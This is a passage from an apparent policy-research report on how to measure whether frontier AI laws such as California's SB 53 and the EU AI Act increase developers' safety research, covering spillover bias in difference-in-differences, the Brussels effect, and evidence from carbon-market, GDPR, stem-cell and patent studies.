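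Mealli and Viviens show how much this can matter with David Card and Alan Krueger's study of the minimum wage. In 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05, and Card and Krueger compared fast-food restaurants there with restaurants in eastern Pennsylvania. Average employment per restaurant rose from 20.44 to 21.03 full-time workers in New Jersey and fell from 23.33 to 21.17 in Pennsylvania, which gives an estimate of 2.75 extra workers per restaurant. Most of that comes from the fall in Pennsylvania. If some Pennsylvanians had crossed the border for better pay, the wage rise itself would have caused part of the fall, and the estimate would be too high.

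Covered developers also affect one another. If five labs bid for the same few researchers, each may add fewer papers than it would if the law covered it alone. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, separates the effect of a unit's own treatment from the effect of its neighbours' treatment. $\tau_1$ contains both, so it is the effect of covering all five labs at once.

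### How a law reaches other developers

The table shows the most likely direction of each spillover. The estimated effect on covered developers is too low if the spillover is positive and too high if it is negative.

| Channel | Spillover on comparison developers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| They copy frameworks and published methods | Positive | Too low |
| Customers ask them for the same assurances | Positive | Too low |
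| They share outside evaluators with covered developers | Positive or negative | Either |
| Covered developers compete for their safety researchers | Negative | Too high |
| Covered developers move projects to them | Positive | Too low |
| Covered developers withhold releases | Unclear | Either |
| They relax because others carry the burden | Negative | Too high |

Copying is easy because covered developers have to publish so much. A careful study leaves out paperwork, so a copied framework matters only if the developer then does research to follow it. A published testing method is more likely to lead to new papers elsewhere. Research topics seem to spread this way. In a study discussed by Mealli and Viviens, researchers looked at American universities that began admitting women. They warn that scholars at other universities may have taken up gender-related topics before their own institution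 made the change.

Customers could also influence developers the law does not cover. A bank that receives a risk assessment from one AI supplier may start to expect one from the others, including those too small for the law to cover. How much safety research this produces depends on what the bank will accept, and a completed questionnaire may be enough.

Outside evaluators can help or hurt comparison developers. An evaluator that builds a test for a covered developer can reuse it for a smaller one with little extra work. But if Illinois's audits take up most of evaluators' time from 2028, smaller developers may wait longer for evaluations or go without them.

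Competition for researchers is probably the strongest negative channel in the short run, because training more of them takes years. If the law only moves researchers between companies, and they are equally productive at both kinds of company, the total number of papers stays the same. With 5 covered developers and 15 comparison developers, an estimate of 4 then means that each covered developer gained 3 papers and each comparison developer lost 1.

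A covered developer could also hand a risky project to an independent company below the thresholds. The project's safety papers would go with it, so the comparison group would appear to produce more safety research even if the field as a whole did not. A withheld release is harder to classify. It may send customers and money to comparison developers, which could spend more on safety research or move their safety staff onto products to meet the new demand.

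Finally, a comparison developer may decide it needs to do less safety research because larger rivals now have to do it. This is most plausible for work that everyone can use once it is published, such as a test for biological risks. Publishing such work can therefore lead one developer to build on it and another to cancel its own project.

### The Brussels effect

The best-known account of regulatory spillovers is legal scholar Anu Bradford's Brussels effect, in which EU rules become global practice. Companies may apply EU rules to all their customers because that is cheaper than running two versions of a product. Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* quotes Bradford as saying that "market forces alone are often sufficient". Other governments may also copy the rules into their own law.

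According to Crum (2025), *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, the Brussels effect requires the EU to have a large market, a capable regulator and a preference for strict standards. It also requires that companies cannot easily shift their business to other markets, and that treating European customers differently from others is costly.

The strongest evidence comes from the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022) followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the law took effect to 6 months after. Websites substantially reduced their contacts with outside web technology providers, including websites the law did not bind. A difference-in-differences study that used those unbound websites as its comparison group would have subtracted part of the GDPR's effect from its estimate.

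The evidence for AI is much thinner. Before the AI Act passed, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, were fairly confident that parts of it would spread beyond the EU, while Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted only a limited Brussels effect. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy documents of companies that offer language models and found that only Mistral, a European company, explicitly referred to the Act. This is weak evidence against a Brussels effect, because the Act's duties for these models mostly do not concern privacy and had applied for only a few months.

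Other governments have rarely copied the Act's requirement that developers evaluate their models, which is the part of the Act closest to research. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own. Only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models.

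Schwab and colleagues also summarise a dispute over whether companies can split their compliance by market. One side argues that a developer can sell the same trained model everywhere and supply the full European documentation only to Europeans. The other argues that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the code will probably follow it worldwide rather than maintain two models. The second argument fits research better, because a developer that has learned how to test a model for dangerous capabilities has that knowledge in every market.

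Even if the second argument is right, much of the Brussels effect would not bias a study of the EU Act. A developer that has European duties and also follows them in Brazil is a covered developer, so its extra research is part of $\tau_1$. The bias arises only when a developer *without* those duties changes its research. The code's list of signatories may include such developers, since most of the companies that signed in full probably have no systemic-risk duties. If some of them follow the code's safety chapter anyway, the Act has affected the comparison group.

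Crum doubts that AI regulation will repeat the GDPR's history. AI's harms are more uncertain than those from data collection, and companies may want regulation because it helps customers trust their products. Many AI applications lack the network effects of internet platforms, so companies can adapt them to each market. The Act also leaves many of its standards for later, which makes it hard to copy. Crum expects something closer to *experimentalist governance*, in which governments, including the EU, keep their own rules, watch one another's results and copy what seems to work.

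Crum made this argument in advance, without data on what companies did. The point about separate markets also fits products built on AI, such as medical devices, better than it fits the few companies that train the largest models. But if Crum is right, the effect of one law is also harder to isolate, because legislators in California could read the EU's rules before writing SB 53, and European regulators can now learn from California. Without the EU Act, California might have passed a different SB 53 or none, so it is unclear what rules a developer subject to both laws would otherwise have faced.

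### When a rule for one company lets another do less

Laufer and colleagues provide the most precise account of a negative spillover in AI. In their model, the maker of a general-purpose model first brings it to a safety level $\beta_0$. A specialist then adapts it for a particular use and raises its safety to $\beta_1$. Revenue grows with the safety of the finished product, and the two companies share it. Each company's costs grow with the square of the safety it adds. In their simplest example all the constants equal 1, so if the companies split the revenue equally, their profits are

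$$\text{maker: } \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - \beta_0^2 \qquad\qquad \text{specialist: } \tfrac{1}{2}\beta_1 - (\beta_1 - \beta_0)^2$$

Without regulation, each adds 0.25 and the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49. This looks harmless, since the product already exceeds it. But the maker now knows that the specialist will have to reach 0.49 whatever happens. If the maker continues to add 0.25, it earns

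$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.5 - 0.25^2 = 0.1875$$

If it adds nothing, the specialist does all the work and the maker earns

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.49 - 0 = 0.245$$

The maker therefore stops investing in safety. The specialist still makes a tiny profit of about 0.005, so it stays in business, and the product's safety ends up at 0.49 instead of 0.5. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 makes the product less safe, by up to a quarter. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, and one above 0.5 can't lower safety.

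Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the two companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. The proof assumes that safety is the only quality that matters, that costs have the form above, that the law binds only the specialist, and that the maker is certain the specialist will comply. The least realistic assumption is probably that the specialist can make up for anything the maker leaves undone. A company that adapts a model to screen patients may be able to correct its medical errors, but would struggle to prevent people from getting its help with a weapon.

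The result depends on leaving the maker unregulated. If the law in the same example requires safety of 0.5 from the maker and 1 from the finished product, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Each company benefits when the other invests more, but without these requirements neither can rely on the other to do so.

A difference-in-differences study could badly misread the backfiring case. Suppose a researcher measures how much safety each company adds, with specialists as the covered group and makers as the comparison group. The specialist's contribution rises from 0.25 to 0.49, and the maker's falls from 0.25 to 0:

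$$(0.49 - 0.25) - (0 - 0.25) = 0.49$$

The study would report a large positive effect of a law that made the product slightly less safe.

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois bind makers, so the theorem doesn't predict that they will backfire. In this version of the model, a minimum for the maker alone doesn't make the specialist do less, because the specialist adds 0.25 whatever the maker has done. The model contains no rival makers, so we can't use it to predict whether smaller developers will do less safety research because the largest ones must do more.

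### Separating developers by their links

If spillovers reach only some comparison developers, a researcher can move those developers into a group of their own. Suppose 5 of the 15 invented comparison developers have close links to covered ones, and 10 have almost none. The linked developers added 4 papers each and the distant ones added 1, which gives the same average increase of 2 as before. With only the distant developers as the comparison group, the law's effects are

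$$\text{covered: } 6 - 1 = 5 \qquad\qquad \text{linked: } 4 - 1 = 3$$

and the total is 5 × 5 + 5 × 3 = 40. Butts gets both effects from one regression by adding a term for the linked group:

$$Y_{i,t} = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta \, (D_i \times Post_t) + \gamma \, (S_i \times Post_t) + \varepsilon_{i,t}$$

Here $S_i = 1$ for a comparison developer with close links, so $\beta$ is 5 and $\gamma$ is 3. The researcher doesn't need to know how the spillovers work or how quickly they fade, but $S_i$ has to equal 1 for every comparison developer the spillovers reach.

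Butts applied this to the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal programme that began building dams and supplying cheap electricity in the 1930s. In an ordinary comparison of counties from 1940 to 2000, the programme appears to have reduced farm employment by 5.1 percent a decade and raised factory employment by 5.6 percent. Butts separated out counties within 200 miles of the programme's area, in four 50-mile rings. The estimated fall in farm employment grew to 7.4 percent, because nearby counties had lost farm workers too, probably to better-paid factory jobs inside the area. The estimated rise in factory employment shrank to 3.5 percent and was no longer statistically significant, because factory employment had fallen in nearby counties, which had made the programme look more successful in the ordinary comparison.

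The choice between near and distant comparisons can determine whether a policy seems to work. Butts describes two studies of Empowerment Zones, poor areas of the United States where businesses received tax breaks. One compared the zones with areas that had applied unsuccessfully, mostly far away, and found large reductions in poverty. The other compared the zones with areas within 1,000 feet and found no significant effect. Both results make sense if the areas just outside the zones also benefited.

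In place of distance in miles, a researcher could measure the links between AI developers by how many papers they have written together, how often staff move between them, and whether they use the same evaluators or sell to the same customers. Like exposure, these links should be measured with data from before the bill. Several levels of linkage, similar to Butts's rings, would be more informative than two, although 15 comparison developers are too few for many levels.

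Which link to measure also depends on the kind of spillover. Joint papers should predict which developers copy a method, while past staff moves should predict which ones lose researchers. If developers have both kinds of link, positive and negative spillovers may cancel out, so $\gamma$ could be small even if the law affected those developers.

Without the law, distant developers must also have followed the same trend as covered ones. The design is weakest here for AI, because a developer that shares no staff, customers or research topics with Anthropic or OpenAI probably differs from them in most other ways. Defining "linked" broadly leaves few distant developers and a noisy estimate, while defining it narrowly leaves affected developers in the comparison group.

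Some methods instead assume that spillovers stay inside clusters, such as villages or schools. *Efficient difference-in-differences estimation under partial interference with incremental propensity score policies* (2026) uses this assumption to estimate the effects on treated units and their neighbours. It also assumes that, without treatment, treated units would have followed the same trend as untreated units with no treated neighbours. For AI, this would require a research community that has no covered developer and doesn't learn from other communities. Chinese developers come closest, but they read the same papers as other developers.

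A more modest option is to compare covered and uncovered developers with equally strong links to the rest of the covered group. Celli and colleagues show that this can work even when spillovers reach everyone, if the researcher can measure the links and spillovers of a given strength affect both groups equally. This comparison estimates what legal coverage adds for a developer already exposed to the law through others, not the law's total effect.

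### Forecasts and bounds

Celli and colleagues prefer forecasts when the law affects every developer, directly or indirectly. The researcher uses each developer's own history to predict what it would have published without the law, then subtracts the prediction from what it did publish. Doing this for both groups gives separate estimates of $\tau_1$ and $\tau_0$, and the researcher doesn't need to know which developers influence which others.

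A forecast works only if the history behind it contains no early responses to the law and comes from a stable process that would have continued without the law. Celli and colleagues consider the method more credible in the short term than over many years. Safety research is hard to forecast even in the short term, because the field has grown fast and AI tools are changing how much a researcher can produce. In the invented example, the comparison developers published 4 papers in each of the two periods before the law, so a simple forecast for the next period is also 4. They published 6, and the method would attribute both extra papers to the law even if they resulted from faster growth across the whole field.

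Mealli and Viviens show that a researcher who knows only the direction of the spillover can still bound the law's effect on covered developers. The effect is at least 4 if the law did not reduce research at comparison developers, and at most 4 if it did not increase research there. The table of channels includes spillovers in both directions, so a researcher studying AI laws would need evidence about which channels were strongest, perhaps from staff moves or citations to covered developers' methods.

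The researcher can also put bounds on the size of the spillover. If it lies between −1 and +1 papers, the law added between 3 and 5 papers at each covered developer, and between 0 and 40 in total. The conclusion about covered developers is much more robust than the conclusion about the field, because a spillover of −1 is enough to eliminate the total effect, while eliminating the effect on covered developers would require a spillover of −4.

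Another reasonable assumption is that the law affected covered developers more strongly than the others. Mealli and Viviens prove that the estimate then has the right sign, so the law must have increased research at covered developers. But the law may still have added no research overall, since the assumption allows a gain of 3 papers at each covered developer and a loss of 1 at each of the others.

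Finally, the researcher can drop the comparison between groups and assume a limit on how much each group would have changed without the law. If neither group's average would have moved by more than 2 papers in either direction, the effect is between 4 and 8 at covered developers and between 0 and 4 at the others. The total effect is then between 20 and 100 papers a quarter. This range is wide, but it doesn't depend on parallel trends or on a developer unaffected by the law.

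### Spillovers that reach every developer equally

The linked and distant developers gave an estimate of 5 because the distant ones' increase of 1 paper stood for growth without the law. Suppose that increase also came from the law, perhaps because the public debate over it made safety research more attractive everywhere. The law then added 6 papers at each covered developer, 4 at each linked one and 1 at each distant one:

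$$5 \times 6 + 5 \times 4 + 10 \times 1 = 60$$

The data can't distinguish this case from the one in which the total was 40. In the regression, the period effect $\lambda_t$ absorbs any change that all developers share, whether it comes from the law or from a new source of funding. Different weights or a better measure of links can't recover that change, because every comparison between developers subtracts it.

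Butts assumes that spillovers fade with distance, and warns that this assumption can fail when a shock spreads through the whole economy. It could easily fail in AI research, because a paper posted online is available to every developer on the same day. Interviews and citations could show that distant developers had responded to the law, but a researcher estimating how many more papers they published because of it would still have to predict how many they would have published without it.

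## What studies of regulation and research have found

No published study appears to have estimated whether an AI law makes developers do more safety research. SB 53's duties have applied for less than a year. Researchers have studied how AI laws and policies affected other outcomes, including patents, medical devices and campaign material. Economists have also measured how older policies changed research on low-carbon technology and stem cells. These studies give a rough idea of how large an effect to expect, and some contain mistakes that a study of SB 53 could easily repeat.

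### Written responses to AI laws

Most people who share AI models publicly do not mention the EU AI Act. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched more than 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe a model, dataset or application), about a million discussions and 73 million commits (saved changes to a project) on Hugging Face, the largest platform for publishing models and datasets. Their data run to September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models. Only 1,394 cards, or 0.033 percent, mentioned the Act, along with 41 discussions and 132 commits.

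Two people read every match, which was necessary because the search term "AIA" produced about 1,400 false matches, many from projects on Arosi, a language whose standard code is "aia". About four in five of the cards that did mention the Act contained a short statement on compliance or responsibility, such as that the model complied with the Act or that users had to make sure their own use did. Owners seldom explained how they had complied.

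These counts are weak evidence about research. They would not include a developer who tested a model more thoroughly because of the Act but didn't name the Act. They also lack a comparison group, and most developers on the platform have no systemic-risk duties. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues did find one clear early response. The owners of two older image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, retired them partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements. A count of safety papers would not include a company that withdraws a model instead of studying its risks.

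The largest developers have mostly weakened their safety frameworks when revising them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through 12 pairs of consecutive versions and found that three-quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. The developers' own accounts of their revisions did not clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes, and the share was higher for weakenings (70 percent) than for strengthenings (52 percent). SB 53 requires a large developer to justify a material change to its framework, but not to list each commitment it altered.

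The threat of fines for breaking a framework could have caused some of this weakening, but so could competition between companies, and Zhu's data can't separate the two. Only seven developers had published more than one version, and SB 53 probably covers most of them, so there are almost no uncovered developers to compare them with. The coding also needs an independent check, because a Claude model did the first pass and only Zhu checked it by hand. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published more framework versions than any other developer in the sample.

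State laws on AI in American election campaigns allow a better comparison, because some states passed them and others did not. Some of these laws require candidates to disclose AI-generated material, and others prohibit it in some form. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) compared candidates before and after their state's law with candidates elsewhere in the same years. It found no detectable effect overall on the amount of AI-generated content. Federal candidates used slightly less of it when their state had a law, but the researchers caution that this is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. The study also used the standard regression, which can give misleading results when laws start at different dates, as these did.

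When the same study controlled less fully for permanent differences between states, candidates in states with a prohibition appeared to use 15 percent *more* AI-generated content. States where candidates already used a lot of AI may have been more likely to pass a law, just as AI safety laws cover the companies that already publish the most safety research.

The researchers also checked 505 posts on X with images that their detector had marked as AI-generated, and found no disclosures. Some of the candidates who posted them presumably had no duty to disclose, but the result still suggests that a disclosure law may achieve little when outsiders can't easily tell who is breaking it.

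### Europe compared with other countries

Several studies treat the whole EU, or one of its members, as the regulated group. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) used applications to the European Patent Office to test the common claim that EU rules suppress innovation. For AI, they compared the average for 2016–2020 with 2021, the year the Commission proposed the AI Act. For privacy technology, they compared 2015–2017 with 2019–2022, before and after the GDPR began to apply. Their stricter count, meant to capture higher-quality patents, includes only those with applicants from several countries or inventors from at least three.

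| Growth in patent applications | EU | US | Rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, all patents | 97.9% | 78.6% | 102.3% |
| AI, stricter count | 126.7% | 104.9% | Not given |
| Privacy technology, all patents | 22.6% | 47.4% | 40.4% |
| Privacy technology, stricter count | 70.9% | 44.2% | Not given |

Tomić and Dragičević emphasise that AI patents grew 19 percentage points faster in the EU than in the US, but EU growth was about 4 points slower than in the rest of the world. The sign of the estimate therefore depends on which countries are used to predict how EU patents would have grown without the AI Act.

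The dates are an even bigger problem. The 2021 proposal did not yet cover general-purpose models, and many of the inventions in patent applications from 2021 must have been under way before it came out in April. So the study could detect at most an early response to a draft.

Tomić and Dragičević argue that inventors responded to years of signals from the EU, such as its 2018 AI strategy and 2020 white paper, rather than to the proposal itself. They used a running total of the EU's policy documents on AI to explain European patenting. Once they included this total, the proposal had no significant effect of its own. But a running total can only rise, and AI patenting was rising almost everywhere, so the two could move together even if no inventor had read the documents. Researchers studying SB 53 should be wary of measuring anticipation this way, because the number of bills, reports and hearings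 on AI has also risen year after year.

Tomić and Dragičević's synthetic control for AI gives weaker evidence of an effect. A weighted average of the United States, Britain, South Korea and Switzerland followed the EU's AI patents closely before 2021, and the EU then moved 3.8 percentage points above it. To see whether that was unusual, they repeated the calculation for each of the 11 countries in the comparison pool, as if that country had proposed the law. The EU's result ranked seventh of the 12, so it was not unusual.

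Public spending is another difficulty. The EU introduced its AI rules alongside large public investments, including a 43-billion-euro programme for computer chips, and the two rose together so closely that Tomić and Dragičević could not separate their effects. They consider the GDPR a cleaner test because the EU did not pair it with subsidies for privacy technology. After the GDPR, the EU lagged the US by 25 points on all patents but led by 27 on a stricter count that required inventors or applicants from several countries. They interpret this as a shift from low-value patents to valuable ones, although the stricter count measures international teamwork as well as quality. A study of safety papers could find a similar reversal if it counted only major papers instead of all of them.

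Graham and Nur Akcan (2026), in *Diagnosing the impact of the EU AI Act on market access*, used six years of data on AI-enabled medical devices to compare approvals, patent filings and venture capital for start-ups and smaller firms before and after the Act was announced. They found no sustained, statistically significant change, apart from a difference in averages between EU and non-EU countries in one dataset. The EU has since postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, so companies have had little reason to change yet. Even a strong law could produce this result if companies waited until its requirements were about to apply.

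The most dramatic estimate comes from a master's thesis. Ion (2025), in *AI in Business*, compared businesses' use of AI in France and Britain and estimated that the AI Act had reduced it in France by 35 percentage points, a result short of the usual standard of statistical significance. It deserves almost no weight:

- The only year after the policy is 2024, but the Act's first provisions did not apply until February 2025.
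- The estimate was positive until Ion added three control variables. With two countries and one later year, these leave very little variation to learn from.
- One of the controls measures a country's rules and ethical frameworks for AI, which may remove part of the effect that the thesis was meant to find.
- The figures come from a dataset on the website Kaggle, in which British adoption falls sharply. Official British figures quoted in the thesis show it rising by 5 points, to 15 percent of businesses, in the year to September 2024.

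Ion advises caution and notes that the policy was very new. The thesis is still a useful warning, because researchers studying SB 53 would also be tempted to use many control variables with very few independent observations.

### National policies to promote AI

*Innovation Policies and Inventors' Productivity*, by Liu, Moshirian and colleagues, has a stronger design and far more data, but most of the policies it covers support researchers instead of placing duties on them. Liu and colleagues followed AI inventors in 42 countries from 2006 to 2019. They compared each country that adopted a national AI policy only with countries that had not yet adopted one or never did, which avoids the errors of the standard regression.

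After a policy, the share of an inventor's patents that were novel, meaning unlike any other patent from the same year, rose by 2.8 percentage points, or about 11 percent of its average. Total patents fell by about 9 percent relative to the comparison countries, though they kept growing in absolute terms. Average citations fell too. Liu and colleagues conclude that the policies moved inventors towards riskier projects, which fail more often and take longer. Eight years after a policy, the number of patents in the top 1 percent by citations had risen above the level expected without the policy, but the total number of patents was still lower than expected.

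If safety research responds the same way, a law could raise the safety share while reducing the number of papers, at least for a while. A study that ended after a year or two might report the initial fall and miss a later recovery.

Liu and colleagues also separated the policies by type. Policies that set legal or ethical standards lowered both novelty and the number of patents. Funding and infrastructure policies also lowered the number of patents, but they raised novelty. This is the closest any of these studies comes to estimating the effect of AI rules on AI research, but the evidence is weak. Even the policies that set standards were meant to promote AI. Those policies were also mostly European, so anything else that slowed European inventors at the time would look like an effect of the standards.

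Patents reveal technical details, so a fall in patents might mean only that inventors had begun to hide their work. Liu and colleagues therefore looked at military AI, where secrecy should matter most, and found no significant change. A researcher studying SB 53 could run a similar check on papers about cyberattacks. If publications fell mainly on topics where disclosure is dangerous or embarrassing, developers might be withholding research rather than doing less of it.

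Early trends and spillovers give more reason for doubt. Liu and colleagues argue that governments adopted these policies to seize an opportunity, not in response to a decline, and inventors' output showed little sign of a different trend before adoption. But in their national data, countries where the number of AI inventors was already falling were more likely to adopt a policy. They also found that a larger share of citations crossed borders after adoption. They count this as a benefit, but inventors in the comparison countries may therefore have learned from the policies' results.

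### Two sides of a threshold in the carbon market

The EU's carbon market comes closest to providing the comparison that a study of AI laws needs. Since 2005, it has required operators of large industrial plants to hold tradable permits for their emissions. The rules apply to individual installations, so two similar firms can face different duties because one runs a plant just large enough to be covered. Calel and Dechezleprêtre used this feature in *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016). They identified over 5,500 regulated firms in data on more than 30 million, matched them with similar unregulated firms, and compared how the two groups' patenting changed.

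"Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change" (Calel and Dechezleprêtre, 2016) found that the European Union's carbon market raised low-carbon patenting at regulated firms by as much as 10 percent, without reducing their patenting of other technologies. In this report's terms, both the output of low-carbon patents and their share of all patents rose.

Regulated firms filed only a small share of Europe's low-carbon patents, so their increase raised Europe's total by nearly 1 percent. AI laws cover companies that do a much larger share of the relevant research. In the invented example, the five covered developers would have published 14 papers each without the law and the 15 comparison developers 6 each, for a total of 160. A 10 percent increase at the covered developers would add 7 papers, or about 4 percent of the total.

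Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked for an effect on companies outside the market and found none. That supports their use of unregulated firms as a comparison group, although no comparison between firms can detect a spillover that reached all of them equally. Ciaccio, Moscone and Tosetti (2025) argue in *Environmental Policy and Firm Performance in Europe* that trading also links the regulated firms to each other in ways that can change the policy's intended effect. For example, a company that invents a cleaner process can sell its spare permits to another company, which then has less reason to invent one itself. SB 53 has no permits to trade, so this particular problem doesn't carry over to AI.

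Firms could have responded to the EU carbon market before trading began in 2005, because the EU passed the directive in 2003. A 2004 baseline might therefore include some preparation. A researcher with thousands of firms and long patent records can use an earlier baseline without losing much precision, but this is much harder with five AI companies.

Firms can also respond to a rule without doing research. In a later study of British companies, Calel found that the carbon market had encouraged firms to invent new technology rather than adopt existing technology, whereas earlier schemes of this kind had done the reverse. Calel attributes the difference to the state of the technologies. The same could apply to AI, since developers have to invent tests only where good ones don't already exist. A law might therefore have more effect on research into loss of control, where methods are less settled,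 than on research into tests for well-understood weaknesses.

### Limits and money in stem-cell research

In August 2001, the US government allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells for the first time, but only for work on cell lines that already existed. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) studied how this changed American science. According to ITIF (2012), a Washington think tank, its main result was that American output was 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. ITIF calls the policy a ban on federal funding, which is misleading because there had been no such funding before.

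Furman and colleagues note that nobody knew in advance what form the policy would take, so scientists could not prepare for its particular limits. The years before 2001 are therefore a better baseline for that policy than 2025 is for SB 53, because developers could read the bill and lobby on it for months before it passed.

Scientists later adapted to the limits, and from 2003 on, researchers at elite American institutions and Americans with partners abroad drove the field's growth in the United States. If the limits led Americans to do more of their work with foreign partners, the policy raised foreign output, and any comparison with foreign scientists exaggerates the American loss. Well-funded institutions also found it easier to work around the limits. The companies that AI laws cover are the richest in their field, so they may be able to do the same.

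In 2004, California responded to the federal limits by committing 3 billion dollars over ten years to stem-cell research. *The Effect of Targeted Increases in Science Funding* uses a synthetic control to estimate that the state then produced 20 percent more stem-cell publications than it would have otherwise, with little change in the quality of the average paper. This spending was a spillover from the federal policy, so a study of the whole country after 2004 would combine the effect of the limits with the effect of California's attempt to offset them.

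SB 53 will probably have a smaller effect than the Californian programme, which spent billions of dollars on one field and raised publications by a fifth. SB 53 gives developers no money, and its fines are small compared with their revenue.

### The Porter hypothesis

Economists have long disagreed about whether regulation helps or hurts innovation. The best-known argument that it can help is the *Porter hypothesis*, which the business scholars Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde set out in 1995. They argued that well-designed regulation prompts firms to innovate, and that the innovations partly or fully offset the cost of compliance.

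The weak version of the hypothesis is that regulation leads to some innovation, and the strong version is that this innovation is valuable enough to leave firms better off than they were without the rule. Tomić and Dragičević report that the weak version has some empirical support, while economists still dispute the strong one. Calel and Dechezleprêtre's 10 percent estimate is evidence for the weak version, but it doesn't show whether the new patents earned firms enough to cover the cost of their permits.

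A study of AI laws and safety research tests only something like the weak version. A law could increase safety research and still cost developers more than they gain. Many supporters of AI regulation would accept that, since they want safer systems whether or not safety is profitable.

Tomić and Dragičević describe several ways regulation might encourage innovation. High standards can push out low-value work, common standards can save firms from developing for many different requirements, and firms may invest more when they expect a rule to last. None of these applies strongly to SB 53. The law lets each developer write its own framework, so it sets no common technical standard, and a federal law could override it. The EU's code of practice is more detailed and European fines are much larger, so the argument that regulation leads to more research is stronger there.

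Critics reply that compliance takes money and staff away from research, that approval procedures slow trial and error, and that uncertainty makes firms postpone investment. They add that fixed compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. On this last point, Ion cites a study of the GDPR by Carl Frey and Giorgio Presidente, which found that companies subject to the regulation lost 8 percent of their profits on average. The losses were concentrated among small and medium-sized firms, while large technology companies such as Google and Facebook suffered no measurable harm.

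This objection applies less to AI laws that exempt small developers or give them lighter duties. A company with billions in revenue can hire lawyers to write a framework without dismissing any researchers. The worry about diverted staff is more serious, because the people who know enough to write a risk assessment would often otherwise be doing safety research. If five researchers at a lab each spend a fifth of their time on reports for California, the lab loses the equivalent of one full-time researcher.

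Other economists think regulation mainly changes the direction of innovation, not its amount. Carbon prices, for example, have moved patenting from combustion engines to cleaner technology. The equivalent for AI developers would be to spend a larger share of their research on safety without doing more research in total. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found no such trade-off between technologies, perhaps because low-carbon work was a small part of the business of the firms they studied. A trade-off seems more likely at AI labs, where safety and capabilities teams compete for the same chips and often for the same people.

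### How closely these policies resemble SB 53

A policy is more likely to increase research if research makes compliance cheaper. The table compares the main cases on whether it does and on the quality of the comparison group.

| Policy | What it asks for or offers | How new research helps | Who was not affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU carbon market | A permit for each ton emitted | A cleaner process needs fewer permits | Similar firms with smaller plants |
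| GDPR | Lawful handling of personal data | Better privacy tools can lower the cost | Firms and countries outside its reach |
| US stem-cell policy | Federal money only for existing cell lines | Hardly at all | Scientists abroad, some of them partners |
| National AI policies | Mostly grants and infrastructure | It attracts funding | Countries with no policy yet |
| Campaign laws | Disclosing or avoiding AI content | Hardly at all | Candidates in other states |
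| SB 53 | A published framework, risk reports and incident reports | It may supply a missing test | Mostly much smaller developers |

The carbon market has the best comparison group, but its incentive is quite different from SB 53's. A firm that cut its emissions further needed fewer permits, so each improvement saved money. Under SB 53, a developer that has published its framework and reports gains nothing more from the state by making its models safer. The law gives it a reason to do research only if it needs new methods to assess a risk or keep a promise in its framework. A closer AI equivalent to the carbon price would be a penalty that rises with the harm a model causes. In Tsoy's model, regulators can raise safety investment by increasing the penalty for accidents or by subsidising the investment directly.

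The campaign laws resemble SB 53 more closely in one respect: many of them require disclosure and leave the underlying activity legal. Their lack of any overall effect is mildly discouraging. But thousands of candidates can ignore a disclosure rule without anyone noticing, while California has only a few large developers to watch and can easily see whether each has published a framework. SB 53 should therefore produce more disclosure than the campaign laws did, though it won't necessarily increase research.

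The stem-cell and national AI policies mostly changed who received public money. They are useful for learning how quickly research shifts when conditions change and how far it spreads across borders, but they are a poor basis for predicting what a private company will do when it has to publish a document.

AI developers might respond more strongly than industrial firms because they already employ safety researchers, can start a new project within weeks, and face intense public attention when something goes wrong. Even so, a disclosure duty with small fines seems a weaker incentive than a price on every ton of carbon, so an effect of more than 10 percent would be surprising. In the invented example, each covered developer would have published 14 papers a quarter without the law, so a 10 percent increase would be 1.4 papers, about a third of the estimated effect of 4.

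## Statistical inference with few regulated developers

Even if the law had no effect and every assumption behind the estimate held, the five covered developers in the invented example might have gained 4 papers relative to the others by chance. One lab may finish several projects in the same quarter while another loses a research team. To judge whether chance could explain the difference, a researcher has to know how much developers' output usually varies, which is hard to estimate from five companies.

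### Thousands of papers from five companies

A large number of papers can hide how few developers are regulated. Suppose a researcher studies the safety share using 2,000 papers, 400 from each covered developer. Papers from one lab are not independent, because they depend on the same budget, managers and publication policy. If Google DeepMind starts keeping its capabilities research private, that one decision changes the safety share of its published papers.

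The variance of the five companies' average share therefore has two parts:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{company}}}{5} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{paper}}}{2000}$$

If 20 percent of papers are about safety, $\sigma_{\text{paper}}$ is 0.4. Suppose each company's share also moves by about 5 percentage points for reasons specific to that company. With 2,000 papers from five companies, the standard error, which measures how far the average typically strays by chance, is then 2.4 percentage points. A researcher who ignored the company-level variation would get 0.9. Collecting 4,000 papers from the same five companies would reduce the standard error only to 2.3, while collecting 2,000 papers from ten companies would reduce it to 1.8.

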